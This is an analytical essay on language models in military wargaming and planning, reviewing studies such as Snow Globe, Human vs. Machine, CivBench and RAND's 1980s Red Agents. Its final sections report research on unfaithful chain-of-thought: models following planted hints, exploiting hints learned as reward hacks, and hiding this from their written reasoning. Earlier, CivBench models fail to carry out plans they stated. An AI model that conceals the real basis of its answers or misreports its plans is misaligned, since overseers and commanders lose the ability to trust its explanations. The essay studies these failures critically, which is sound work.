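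The same limit applies to the most elaborate simulators. Validating a combat model requires comparing its results with real operations or realistic trials. APL calls AFSIM's models physics-based, which is a narrower claim than calling them validated. Modelers can use physics to calculate how far a radar signal travels, but they have to estimate whether the enemy will switch on the radar and how likely a tired crew is to notice the signal and react in time. Corbett's simulator has more basic gaps, since its soldiers can't take cover in buildings or call for artillery. He expects it to remain useful for estimating movement times and the ranges at which fighting will start. The missing buildings matter a great deal for estimating casualties in a village fight.

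Using a language model as the interface to such a simulator can make these gaps harder to see. The specialists who used to spend a month on a scenario also learned which of its numbers were guesses. A commander who types a question and gets a simulated battle back within minutes doesn't learn this. Numbers from test firings and numbers someone estimated look equally reliable on the screen, and telling them apart requires the records behind them.

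## Can text stand in for missing military data?

AlphaStar first learned from an archive of expert games that recorded what each player could see, what the player ordered next and who won, all in a form the agent could use. No comparable archive of real operations exists. Wars are rare, most surviving records are prose written for other purposes, and nobody can replay a battle to find out whether a different order would have worked better.

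Before language models, developers of planning software had to work around the lack of military data. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) described a prototype for the stage of US Army planning at which a staff wargames its options against the enemy's. Its designers assumed they would have little training data, so the tool searched for better plans instead of learning from old ones. The staff entered a plan for each side. The tool changed something in the friendly plan, ran a combat simulation to see whether the change helped, and repeated this many times. To save time, it tried only changes that made sense under doctrine, the official guidance on how a force fights.

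That tool made up for missing data with a simulator and a restricted set of changes. A language model makes up for it with text, which is plentiful but differs from game recordings. A campaign history gives the outcome but only some of the orders and reasons, chosen by an author who already knew how the campaign ended. A model trained on such text may learn military knowledge without learning how officers make decisions.

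### Learning doctrine

A language model picks up general military knowledge during its initial training, from whatever manuals, histories and news its developer collected. Users can add local material in three ways. They can put it in the prompt, as COA-GPT did with excerpts from doctrine. They can use retrieval, in which software searches a document collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Or they can fine-tune the model, which changes the network itself by training it further on specialist text.

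*Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations* describes a prototype wargame in which a single player defends the Baltic states, helped by an adviser running on GPT-3.5 that can draw on a NATO handbook on assessing operations. Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, of the German armed forces' planning office, first developed the game at a NATO hackathon in 2024. They found the adviser useful for looking things up but no replacement for an expert's experience. They also thought that AI systems had seen hardly any military jargon in training.

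Later results suggest that jargon is no longer much of a problem. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed forces and the Department of War, totalling about 126 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Large general models are trained on trillions. After removing duplicates and the weakest 15 per cent, they continued training a small Qwen3 model on the rest. They then trained it on 255,000 questions and answers that language models had written from doctrine and ten years of defence news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. They mixed general material into every stage to preserve the model's other abilities. They took the test questions from passages they had held back.

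| Model | Multiple choice (% correct) | Open questions (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3, before military training | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| The same, after reading the documents | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| The same, after all stages | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Larger Qwen3, no military training | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, no military training | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The second row gives the clearest measure of what the documents add. Training on them alone raised the multiple-choice score by 6.5 points. In the later stages the model trained on questions produced in much the same way as the test, so some of the further gain may come from familiarity with the style. GPT-5's score is probably inflated too, because Park and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove questions whose answers it judged wrong or unsupported. Even so, a general model not adapted to defence answered these questions better than a small specialised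 one.

A specialised model is attractive mainly because it can run on a computer with no network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes one fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Its developers, who also wrote the test questions, report that it equals or beats GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, except in one setting on the combat medic questions and one on general military knowledge. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) presents an earlier series of models trained on unclassified US Army doctrine. In France, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) reports that a small Mistral model gained defence knowledge without losing general ability.

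For published doctrine, language models therefore avoid the obstacle of missing data. But the SALUTE test consists of questions such as what a procedure requires or what an exercise was for, and a model can answer these correctly and still make bad decisions in a crisis.

### What public text leaves out

A plan also depends on facts that no public document contains, such as how many missiles a brigade has left. An armed force knows these facts about its own units and can supply them through the prompt or retrieval, provided the model runs on a system cleared for classified information. When Weller and colleagues tried four small models on their own hardware, some replied conversationally when the game needed only a news article or a game card. Small models have improved a great deal since then, so the remaining obstacles are mainly cost and security approval.

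Retrieval can only find documents that someone has kept, and nobody routinely keeps the Army's planning documents. Wargame records are also hard to obtain. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a 2023 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that there are barriers to accessing wargame data. The data obstacle has therefore shifted from training to retrieval. A developer no longer needs thousands of labelled examples before training starts, but a staff needs an up-to-date, searchable and properly cleared library before it can trust the answers. No library will contain the enemy's secret plans, but human planners also work without them.

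Text helps even less with the shortage of wars. A model may have read hundreds of books about July 1914, but they all describe one crisis. Nuclear-armed major powers have never fought a full-scale war against each other, so there is only theory, memoirs of near misses and fiction about the case that most worries planners. Wargames help to fill the gap, but CSIS calls them a form of synthetic data because even well-researched scenarios only approximate reality. A model trained on wargame records would learn how people behave in wargames. It couldn't learn from those records whether governments behave the same way, so the shortage of data on major war persists.

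### History the model already knows

Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past cases. This is difficult with a language model because its training data probably covers any well-known war, so a correct "prediction" of 1914 may be recalled from that data.

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) describes an early attempt to work around the lack of military data. Language models played the governments of 1914, of 1939 and of China's Warring States period. Each government had a profile of its army, resources and grievances, and could form alliances, mobilise or declare war. The researchers hid the countries' names and changed minor facts so that the models would not recognise the conflict. After six rounds, they compared the models' alliances, mobilisations and declarations of war with the real ones. For the First World War, GPT-4 scored 78 out of 100 on alliances and GPT-3.5 scored 43.

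When the researchers restored the names and told the models to follow history, both scored 97, which shows that even the weaker model could reproduce the alliances of 1914 when asked. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because the researchers also changed the instruction and scored these games after two rounds instead of six.

The researchers argue that play in the anonymous games relied on reasoning rather than memory. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 invented examples in which the First World War never happened, and a world war still broke out in the game. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5 had already been producing senseless wars, such as Britain against France, and showed little sign of recalling the real one. GPT-4's mistakes are better evidence. In one of its seven games, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary, which would be unlikely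 if the model were reproducing history from memory. Still, an island with the world's strongest navy and large colonies is easy to recognise under a false name, and partial recognition could have raised the scores.

A simpler precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

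*B* = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some of the questions had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, and others only after all of it had. Li and colleagues told the models to use only what was known before 2023. If they could do so, they should have forecast both groups equally well. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the groups, and for politics and geopolitics only 33 per cent.

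The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored better (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended in September. The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. Checking the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the leak, because it hardly ever mentioned a later event. The models trained to reason at length mentioned later events least often, yet they had the largest gap.

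These were short forecasting questions rather than campaigns, but a famous battle is probably a worse test because much more has been written about it. A military staff that asks a model to replan the Falklands campaign can't tell whether a good plan comes from reasoning or from published accounts in the training data. Only events after the training data ends are safe to test on, and that date is uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the data may cover events some months after the date the developer states, and that only the release date is a firm limit. This leaves very few usable wars, so researchers have turned to invented crises, which can't be recalled from training data, and compared the models' choices with people's.

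### Do models decide as experts do?

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

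In the first move, the team recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second, the president had used the weapon and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned what to do next. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. They designed the game to have no best choice.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Each model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team, with backgrounds sampled from data on the real players, and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

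| Player | Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | – | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 0.86 |

The models broadly resembled the experts. China's posture affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy affected none of them. The middle column calls for more caution because an action counts as a match if the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often teams chose it. With only 48 expert teams, they could have missed real differences.

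The count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese vessels. It became even more likely to fire when given the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, and in the second move they were more likely to increase defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets, though not to let it fire by itself.

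The models were worst at representing individuals. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". When the researchers asked for a longer discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts in aggressiveness but chose more actions than the experts did, so how human the models looked depended partly on the length requested.

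Text seems to have taught these models roughly what a typical American adviser might do, but little about how advisers differ. Lamparth and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on classified or strategic material would remove the differences between the models and the experts, because fine-tuning makes some choices more likely but guarantees none. They accept that tuning a separate model for each player could make the players more distinct. Their standard is strict, and a wargame designer might be content with a closer match. The obvious experiment is to train a model on some of the expert teams' decisions and test it on the rest. But with only 48 teams, the model would have very little to train on, so trying to imitate decisions runs into the original shortage of data.

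### Newer models and other points of view

Those three models are now old. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The human players were students on US university courses, not security experts. Groups of them played governments or organisations in four crises, concerning the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six options.

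In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases, with Gemini and Claude matching them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the same as the 17 to 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among three to six options.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall to growing complexity, but a difference in procedure may also explain it. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in one answer, so the models may have been responding to a different situation. Each role also had only one group of students, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. The experiment gives little reason to think that newer models have learned to decide as people do, but it was too small, and the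 students' and models' tasks were too different, to show that they haven't.

The models' explanations reveal more about their point of view. All six models most often gave stability and de-escalation as their main justification, in roughly 34 to 38 per cent of each model's explanations. They rarely argued openly about power or defeating a rival. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the explanations and people checked only a sample. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models may be unable to represent the full range of geopolitical reasoning, especially adversarial reasoning.

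One likely cause is the text that the models learned from, though the later training that makes them agreeable assistants may matter as much. The military material that developers add won't correct the bias if it resembles the SALUTE collection, which is in English and mostly American. Weller and colleagues ask whether a model shaped by Western or Eastern sources can represent an opponent with different values, but they don't answer the question. *Human vs. Machine* can't answer it either, because all its teams advised the American side and its sample leaned towards the US perspective. A model could match those experts on every action and still represent China's leaders poorly.

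### When a plausible player is enough

Supporters of AI wargaming can reply that a wargame doesn't need a representative sample of decision-makers. Human games don't have one either. CSIS points out that good players are busy and expensive to bring together, and that Chinese or Russian nationals with government connections are almost impossible to recruit. The article, one of whose three authors works for the AI company Scale AI, proposes fine-tuning models to play such roles. Games would then be cheap enough to run many times from different starting points, and the simulated players would push human players to consider other views.

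This argument is sound when people can check the game's result without relying on the player. If a simulated enemy attacks a supply route that the staff forgot to guard, the route is unguarded whether or not a real enemy would have noticed. The argument also holds for teaching, because a student who has to react to an unexpected move gets useful practice even if no real general would have made it. Weller and colleagues similarly distinguish believable behaviour from behaviour that reaches human ability, and claim only the first for their prototype.

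The argument fails when the conclusion is about the people the models represent. Suppose an analyst runs 500 simulated crises and reports that China backs down in 70 per cent of them. That figure describes the model, the prompt and the scenario, and running another 5,000 games would only measure the same thing more precisely. CSIS accepts that games can't predict the future, yet the same article suggests that synthetic responses could help in "drawing predictive conclusions for specific sides". The experiment with pacifists and sociopaths is evidence against that use, because a model that plays both alike can't be relied on to play a cautious politburo differently from a reckless one.

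It is also difficult to make a language model play a believable opponent. In the German prototype, GPT-3.5 also played the aggressor, and a user could describe its character in a few words, such as "aggressive" or "cooperative". It played simply and favoured military action even when the situation or the prompt called for something subtler. Weller and colleagues suspect that their game's rules encouraged this, and they think reinforcement learning would probably work better for an opponent with a fixed set of moves. The newer models in the student crises tended to cooperate instead. Either habit makes a training game less useful, because officers who always face the same kind of opponent learn to beat only that kind.

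## Can it handle orders that no one listed in advance?

A real enemy or a resourceful staff can do things that no rule book lists. A game-playing agent usually can't, because its designers fix its possible actions before training starts. Its network has one output for each listed action, so it can't choose any other. If someone later thinks of flooding a valley, a programmer has to add that action to the network and the simulator and then train the agent again.

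Some lists were very short. *Terra Nova* (2025) mentions a 2010 agent that learned to play the empire-building game Civilization IV by choosing among four ready-made styles of play, while a pre-programmed controller handled the details.

If the agent commands units individually, the options multiply. COA-GPT's test scenario had 16 friendly units, 17 enemy units and four crossings. Suppose each friendly unit can either attack one of the enemy units or move to one of the crossings. It then has 17 + 4 = 21 options, and any unit's choice can go with any other's, so the number of joint orders is

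21 × 21 × … × 21 (16 times) = 21¹⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹.

A computer that scored a billion joint orders a second would need about 45,000 years to score them all. The actual number of possible joint orders is even larger, because COA-GPT could send a unit to any point on the map. A second round of orders later in the battle would square the number.

### Writing one order without scoring the rest

A language model writes a joint order one piece at a time. If *x* is the prompt and *u*₁ to *u*₁₆ are the orders to the 16 units, the probability of the whole set is

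*p*(*u*₁, …, *u*₁₆ | *x*) = *p*(*u*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*u*₂ | *x*, *u*₁) × … × *p*(*u*₁₆ | *x*, *u*₁, …, *u*₁₅).

The model therefore makes 16 choices, each among about 21 options, instead of one choice among 10²¹. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the model can send artillery to support the tanks it has just ordered forward.

A reinforcement-learning agent can also build its orders piece by piece, but it has to learn from simulated battles which combinations work. A language model has learned from text that artillery supports an advance, so it can avoid the search by giving most absurd combinations a very low probability before any battle takes place.

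Those probabilities measure how well an order fits the prompt and the model's training, not how the battle would end. The model doesn't compare outcomes, so it may have missed a better order. COA-GPT's plans, which lost more friendly units than the other players did, were five of more than 10²¹ possibilities. Monte Carlo tree search can't cover that many either, but it compares the alternatives it tries.

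COA-GPT also chose from a short list of orders, which contained only move and attack. It could not order a unit to fake a crossing at one bridge or to leave the enemy a way out. So when a simulator decides the outcome, part of the action-space obstacle has moved from the agent to the translation of its orders. Removing the list completely requires an umpire that also accepts free text.

### Snow Globe

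*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system that can handle orders no one listed in advance. Hogan and Brennen work at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies. They distinguish quantitative wargames, in which players choose from set types of move and rules determine the results, from qualitative ones, in which players describe in words what they would do. Snow Globe plays qualitative wargames, whereas earlier automation dealt almost entirely with quantitative ones.

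Snow Globe consists mainly of prompts. A player is a language model with a persona, a short written description of who it represents. Each member of a team responds to the situation, and one of them, the leader, combines the answers. The umpire, called "control", is also a language model. The game's only record is its history, a list of text entries describing what has happened. To hide information from a player, the designer gives that player a separate, incomplete history.

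In one of the test games, a province of the fictional country of Azuristan declares independence and asks neighbouring Crimsonia for protection. Both countries have nuclear weapons. A turn runs as follows:

1. The software sends each leader the history, the leader's persona and a question asking what action the leader takes.
2. Each leader writes a plan without seeing the other's.
3. The umpire receives both plans and an instruction to turn them into a coherent account of the next month, or whatever period the designer chooses.
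4. The software adds that account to the history, and the next turn begins.

The umpire's instruction also contains the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." Hogan and Brennen added it because many important events in a crisis, such as riots, aren't any leader's decision. In the published example, Azuristan offers the province tax breaks and Crimsonia proposes talks. The umpire then has several of the province's leaders defect to Azuristan. Neither side had planned the defections, and no one had listed them or the tax breaks in advance.

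Hogan and Brennen say that language models made it possible for the first time to automate this kind of game, which requires reasoning from text to text without training data for the task. A model can prepare the scenario, play, adjudicate and answer questions about the game afterwards, and a person can take over any of these jobs. In another test, a company must respond after its chess robot breaks a child's finger. A small group of people takes 20 minutes or more to play that game, but Snow Globe finished it in less than a minute.

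To see whether personas affect the outcome, Hogan and Brennen played the Azuristan crisis 20 times with each of three pairs of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one game with two doves, four with a dove in Azuristan and a hawk in Crimsonia, and 14 with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the rise to 14 is too large to be. Hogan and Brennen contrast this result with *Human vs. Machine*, in which pacifist and sociopathic advisers made much the same choices. Each hawk was instructed to pursue its goal even if that required starting a war, which may explain part of the contrast. Following such an instruction shows that a model can take direction, which is easier than representing a particular kind of person.

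A later trial suggests that subtler personas are less reliable. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes joint work by In-Q-Tel and the CIA. In a first play-test with a small model, assistants personalised for each participant behaved surprisingly alike, and tended to recommend diplomacy even when that didn't suit their personas. For the main game, in April 2025, the team switched to GPT-4o and offered six contrasting personas, such as "Pacifist" and "Tactician", which responded differently from one another. Three-quarters of those surveyed said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. The game had only six human players, and apparently not all of them answered (three-quarters of six isn't a whole number), but this is still modest evidence that free text can widen the range of options a group considers.

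Snow Globe gets this freedom partly by excluding games in which exact positions on a complicated map are important, which rules out much of what a brigade staff does. Hogan and Brennen also report that the umpire sometimes repeats itself from one move to the next or invents plans that the players never made. They regard invention as necessary, because a model that never made anything up couldn't produce a plan or an outcome. The umpire therefore has to invent the results of the players' actions without inventing the actions, and the prompt can't guarantee this.

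### How RAND automated a crisis in the 1980s

Hogan and Brennen compare Snow Globe with an automated wargame that RAND built in the 1980s to study superpower conflict. Its Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, its Blue Agent made them for the United States, and other models represented third countries and combat. People could replace any of the agents. The agents were rule-based programs, so somebody had to foresee every judgment they might need to make.

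Davis and Stan (1984), in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, explain how to write rules for escalation. The analyst defines the states a conflict can be in by where the fighting is and which weapons are in use, then writes rules for every plausible move from one state to another. Davis and Stan expected this work to be "both painful and interesting" and to take most of 1984. Even then, the rules would apply directly only to a limited range of scenarios.

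RAND was uncertain how either government would behave, so it built several versions of each, known as "Ivans" and "Sams". *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes the procedure. The analyst began with a short essay on one Ivan's view of the world, strategy, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist covering matters such as its willingness to use nuclear weapons. After adding a table of possible escalations, sketches of decisions in a few key situations and a set of guiding principles, the analyst wrote the program, which needed a very large number of if-then rules. Under one rule, an Ivan treated NATO mobilisation as strategic warning of a conventional war in Europe; without such rules, the program had no concept of strategic warning.

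An Ivan still chose from a list of what RAND called "analytic war plans", which defined the strategies open to each agent. An agent could adjust a plan's settings but couldn't write a new plan.

With Snow Globe, the designer only has to write the short essay describing the persona, which goes into the prompt unchanged. The same software can play out a border crisis or a robot accident. Hogan and Brennen acknowledge that RAND's system could explore large wars in much greater detail.

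Writing the rules also had benefits that a persona doesn't provide. An analyst could read the rule behind a decision, change it and run the game again. The agent could also project a plan forward to test it before carrying it out. Experts who disagreed about Soviet behaviour had to state their assumptions, and Davis and colleagues found that this often clarified or settled the dispute. *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) adds that varying the Red Agent's strategy for a war in Europe showed how much an analysis depends on the enemy's strategy, which most combat simulations hid in their data files. A hawk persona in Snow Globe also has to judge what counts as a warning, but nobody has written that judgment down, and it may differ in the next run.

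### Free players and free umpires

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and separates players from umpires, whom the usual division of wargames into rigid and open-ended treats together.

| | Umpire follows fixed rules | Umpire uses judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from set moves** | Go, StarCraft II | Free Kriegsspiel, a 19th-century Prussian army game |
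| **Players can propose anything in words** | Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest | Seminar games, Snow Globe |

They argue that search and reinforcement learning work well in the top left, where a program can score millions of games, and that the rigid moves there leave language models little advantage. They see the best use for language models in the bottom right, where games were impractical to automate until recently. Games in the bottom left are easier to evaluate because fixed rules decide the result, but those rules also limit what players can achieve with words. GenWar Sim has a similar limitation because AFSIM can simulate only what its inputs can express.

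Matlin and colleagues argue that language models are fast approaching human experts in strategic planning and will one day surpass them. But they say there is no standard way to measure an agent's ability over long tasks involving people, and without one it is hard to tell how close the models are. They consider the models less useful at the tactical and operational levels, where the players' experience and the experts' feedback often matter more than the result. They warn that models lose coherence over long texts, a serious weakness in a game whose entire state is a growing text.

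The US Army War College is already trying the open-ended format. Its online journal, War Room (2026), reports that the college's earlier wargames with strict rules produced mixed results. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars tried simpler tabletop exercises in which language models sped up adjudication.

### Following a plan for 300 turns

A Snow Globe crisis may last only a few moves, while a campaign requires a commander to keep a plan going through hundreds of decisions. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this in Civilization VI, where a game can last more than 300 turns and a player can win by conquest, science, religion or several other routes. The models played through 76 software tools, which returned the state of the game as text, and received only the information they asked for.

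Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 played a total of 23 games against the game's built-in opponents and won three, all through science on the easier of two maps. The other map allowed only a military victory, and the models lost all four games there. Twenty-three games are too few to rank the models, and no human or simple scripted player used the same tools for comparison.

A written guide advised the models to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but in the recorded games they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those games, the model never checked during that time. In the other 12 it checked and still lost, so more frequent checks might not have saved many games.

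Andrews and colleagues also compared what the models said they would do with what they did. The guide asked for concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. For *N* stated commitments, of which the model carried out *Y* fully and *P* partly within ten turns, the score was

(*Y* + 0.5*P*) / *N*.

The three models with enough data scored between 48 and 66 per cent. Some of the dropped commitments may have been sensible changes of plan, which the score can't distinguish from forgetting. Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 raised the combined score only from 58 to 63 per cent, so most of the missing actions weren't just late. A commander who approves a model's plan based on its text therefore shouldn't assume that the model will carry it out.

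Long games also expose language models' weaknesses with space and numbers. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that current language-model agents in a similar game can't work out spatial relations from raw coordinates. They also use resources poorly, because a single prompt containing the whole state of the game draws them towards whatever is urgent. The first investment they give up is city development, which brings benefits only later. The paper's own system, designed to correct these faults, scored higher on average than five other language-model agents and was significantly ahead of them all on city development. These results suggest that better organisation around the model can reduce such errors.

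Judging whether an order was good is also hard during a long game. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) compared pairs of positions in eight strategy games. In 8 to 68 per cent of the pairs, the position with the higher score led to the worse outcome. The researchers then saved positions in an open-source relative of Civilization, tried different decisions from each one and played on to compare the results. They used these results to train a language model to judge which of two positions was better. Where the score was misleading, this model was 1.3 to 2 times as accurate as models without this training. The method can show that one order was better than another, but it requires a game that software can save and replay.

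### Commanding many units at once

StarCraft II, which has much larger battles, is where language models have done best against built-in opponents. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 expert advice in its prompt. The model won 75 per cent of its games at level 6 and some at level 7, the hardest level at which the computer doesn't cheat. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a small model with further training won 73 per cent at level 7. These are good results for models of that size, but the built-in opponents are much weaker than the strong human players AlphaStar faced.

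*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, but only to set goals, spending priorities and conditions for attacking, which it does about once a minute of game time. A faster model, JEV, then picks each command from a list of legal ones that ordinary code has prepared. The game doesn't pause while the models work, and JEV typically answers in 0.4 seconds.

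The pair won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7 and lost its only game at level 8, where the computer opponent has an unfair view of the map. On its own, JEV ran out of time against level 2. It never expanded its economy, because the list showed only what it could afford at that moment and it kept spending instead of saving. When there is a plan, the code can remove cheaper purchases from the list until there is enough money to expand. So even a system built on one of the strongest models of 2026 used a fixed list, partly to make the faster model follow the plan.

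The same pair did badly when it had to control every unit in a battle. On 35 small combat maps, with three battles on each, it won seven of 105, compared with three for JEV alone. The average share of enemy units destroyed rose from 17 to 38 per cent, though improvements to the software between the two tests may explain part of the gain. GPT-6 Astra wrote one tactical plan for each map, and JEV then chose every unit's action separately, with the choices running in parallel to save time. The probability of a joint order was therefore

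*p*(*u*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*u*₂ | *x*) × … × *p*(*u*ₙ | *x*),

where *n* is the number of units and no unit's order depends on another's. Ma and colleagues note that nothing in this arrangement lets units divide targets between them, so several may fire at an enemy that one could have destroyed. Writing the orders in sequence, as COA-GPT does, would allow coordination, but the time needed grows with the number of units. A headquarters, which commands a few large formations, can accept that delay. A swarm of drones would have to get its coordination from the machine, within seconds, so the obstacle of joint orders persists there.

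## Do its explanations show why it chose a plan?

A trained game-playing agent gives its commander an action but no reason for it, and the calculation behind the action contains no written reasoning that an officer could question. If the agent attacks a ship, an analyst may want to know whether it attacked because of a particular weapon on board, and whether it would have held fire if the weapon weren't there. Goodman and colleagues gave this example in 2020 and described several ways to look for an answer.

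The simplest way to study why a program chose a plan is to replay the simulated battle and watch, since odd behaviour can reveal a flaw that doesn't show in the score. Analysts can also look inside the network. One method searches for the input that most strongly activates part of the network, which suggests what that part has learned to detect. Another produces a saliency map, which marks the inputs that most affect a decision. In chess, for example, it highlights the pieces that led a program to move its bishop. An analyst can also change one input, such as a ship's weapon, and see whether the decision changes.

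These tools are useful for narrow questions, and a specialist has to run them and interpret the results. A saliency map shows which chess pieces mattered but not how the program evaluated them. Goodman and colleagues called explainability desirable rather than essential, so they could accept these limits.

A language model gives reasons for its plans without any extra tool, as COA-GPT did in its overview of each plan. An officer can ask why the reserve is so far back and get an answer in staff language within seconds, but the answer may not describe how the model arrived at the plan.

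### Good reasons that aren't the real ones

A language model can write a readable plan that tells subordinates what to do, and it can justify that plan persuasively. A faithful explanation is harder to get because it has to describe what led the model to choose the plan. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

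A plan can be readable and well justified without a faithful explanation, as an invented example shows. A brigade has to cross a river by a north or south bridge. The staff gives a language model the mission, the map, the list of units and the notes from the morning briefing, in which the commander remarked that he had always liked the northern route. The model recommends the north bridge and writes clear orders for every battalion. It gives three true reasons: woods hide the approach, the road can carry tanks, and friendly artillery can cover the far bank.

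A sceptical staff officer then runs the prompt 20 times as it is and 20 times without the commander's remark. With the remark, the model recommends the north bridge 18 times. Without it, the model does so only 5 times and otherwise recommends the south bridge, again citing good reasons, such as fewer enemy troops there and a shorter route to the objective. The remark changed most of the recommendations, yet none of the justifications mentioned it. The commander thinks an independent analysis has confirmed his view, but the model has mostly repeated it back to him.

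The justification still has some value, because the woods do hide the approach. But the commander can't tell from it what would change the recommendation. If the enemy burned down the woods, he would expect the model to reconsider, but it might still recommend the north bridge because he likes it.

Human staff officers also find good reasons for the commander's favourite route. But a commander who knows that an officer likes to please can discount that officer's advice, and other officers may disagree. If every headquarters uses the same model, all of them may get advice with the same bias.

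### Planting a hint

Researchers test faithfulness much as the sceptical officer does. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they showed that a model could base its answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalise that answer. A typical cue was an answer suggested by a supposed expert.

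Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a similar test to 12 models whose developers had released them for anyone to run. Young's version works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
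2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep the case only if the model changes its answer to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

(changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers changed to match the hint).

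Chen and colleagues, whose results Young summarises, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used from the prompt 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for more reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. That finding matters for newer models because developers now rely heavily on training with checkable results.

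Young's rates were higher. The 12 models changed their answers to match a hint 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, according to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as judge. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with the models' size. The type of hint also made a large difference:

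| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| A data label attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

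The two hints with the lowest rates are the most like what appears in staff work. A planning prompt may well contain the model's own earlier draft and a senior officer's opinion, but is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key.

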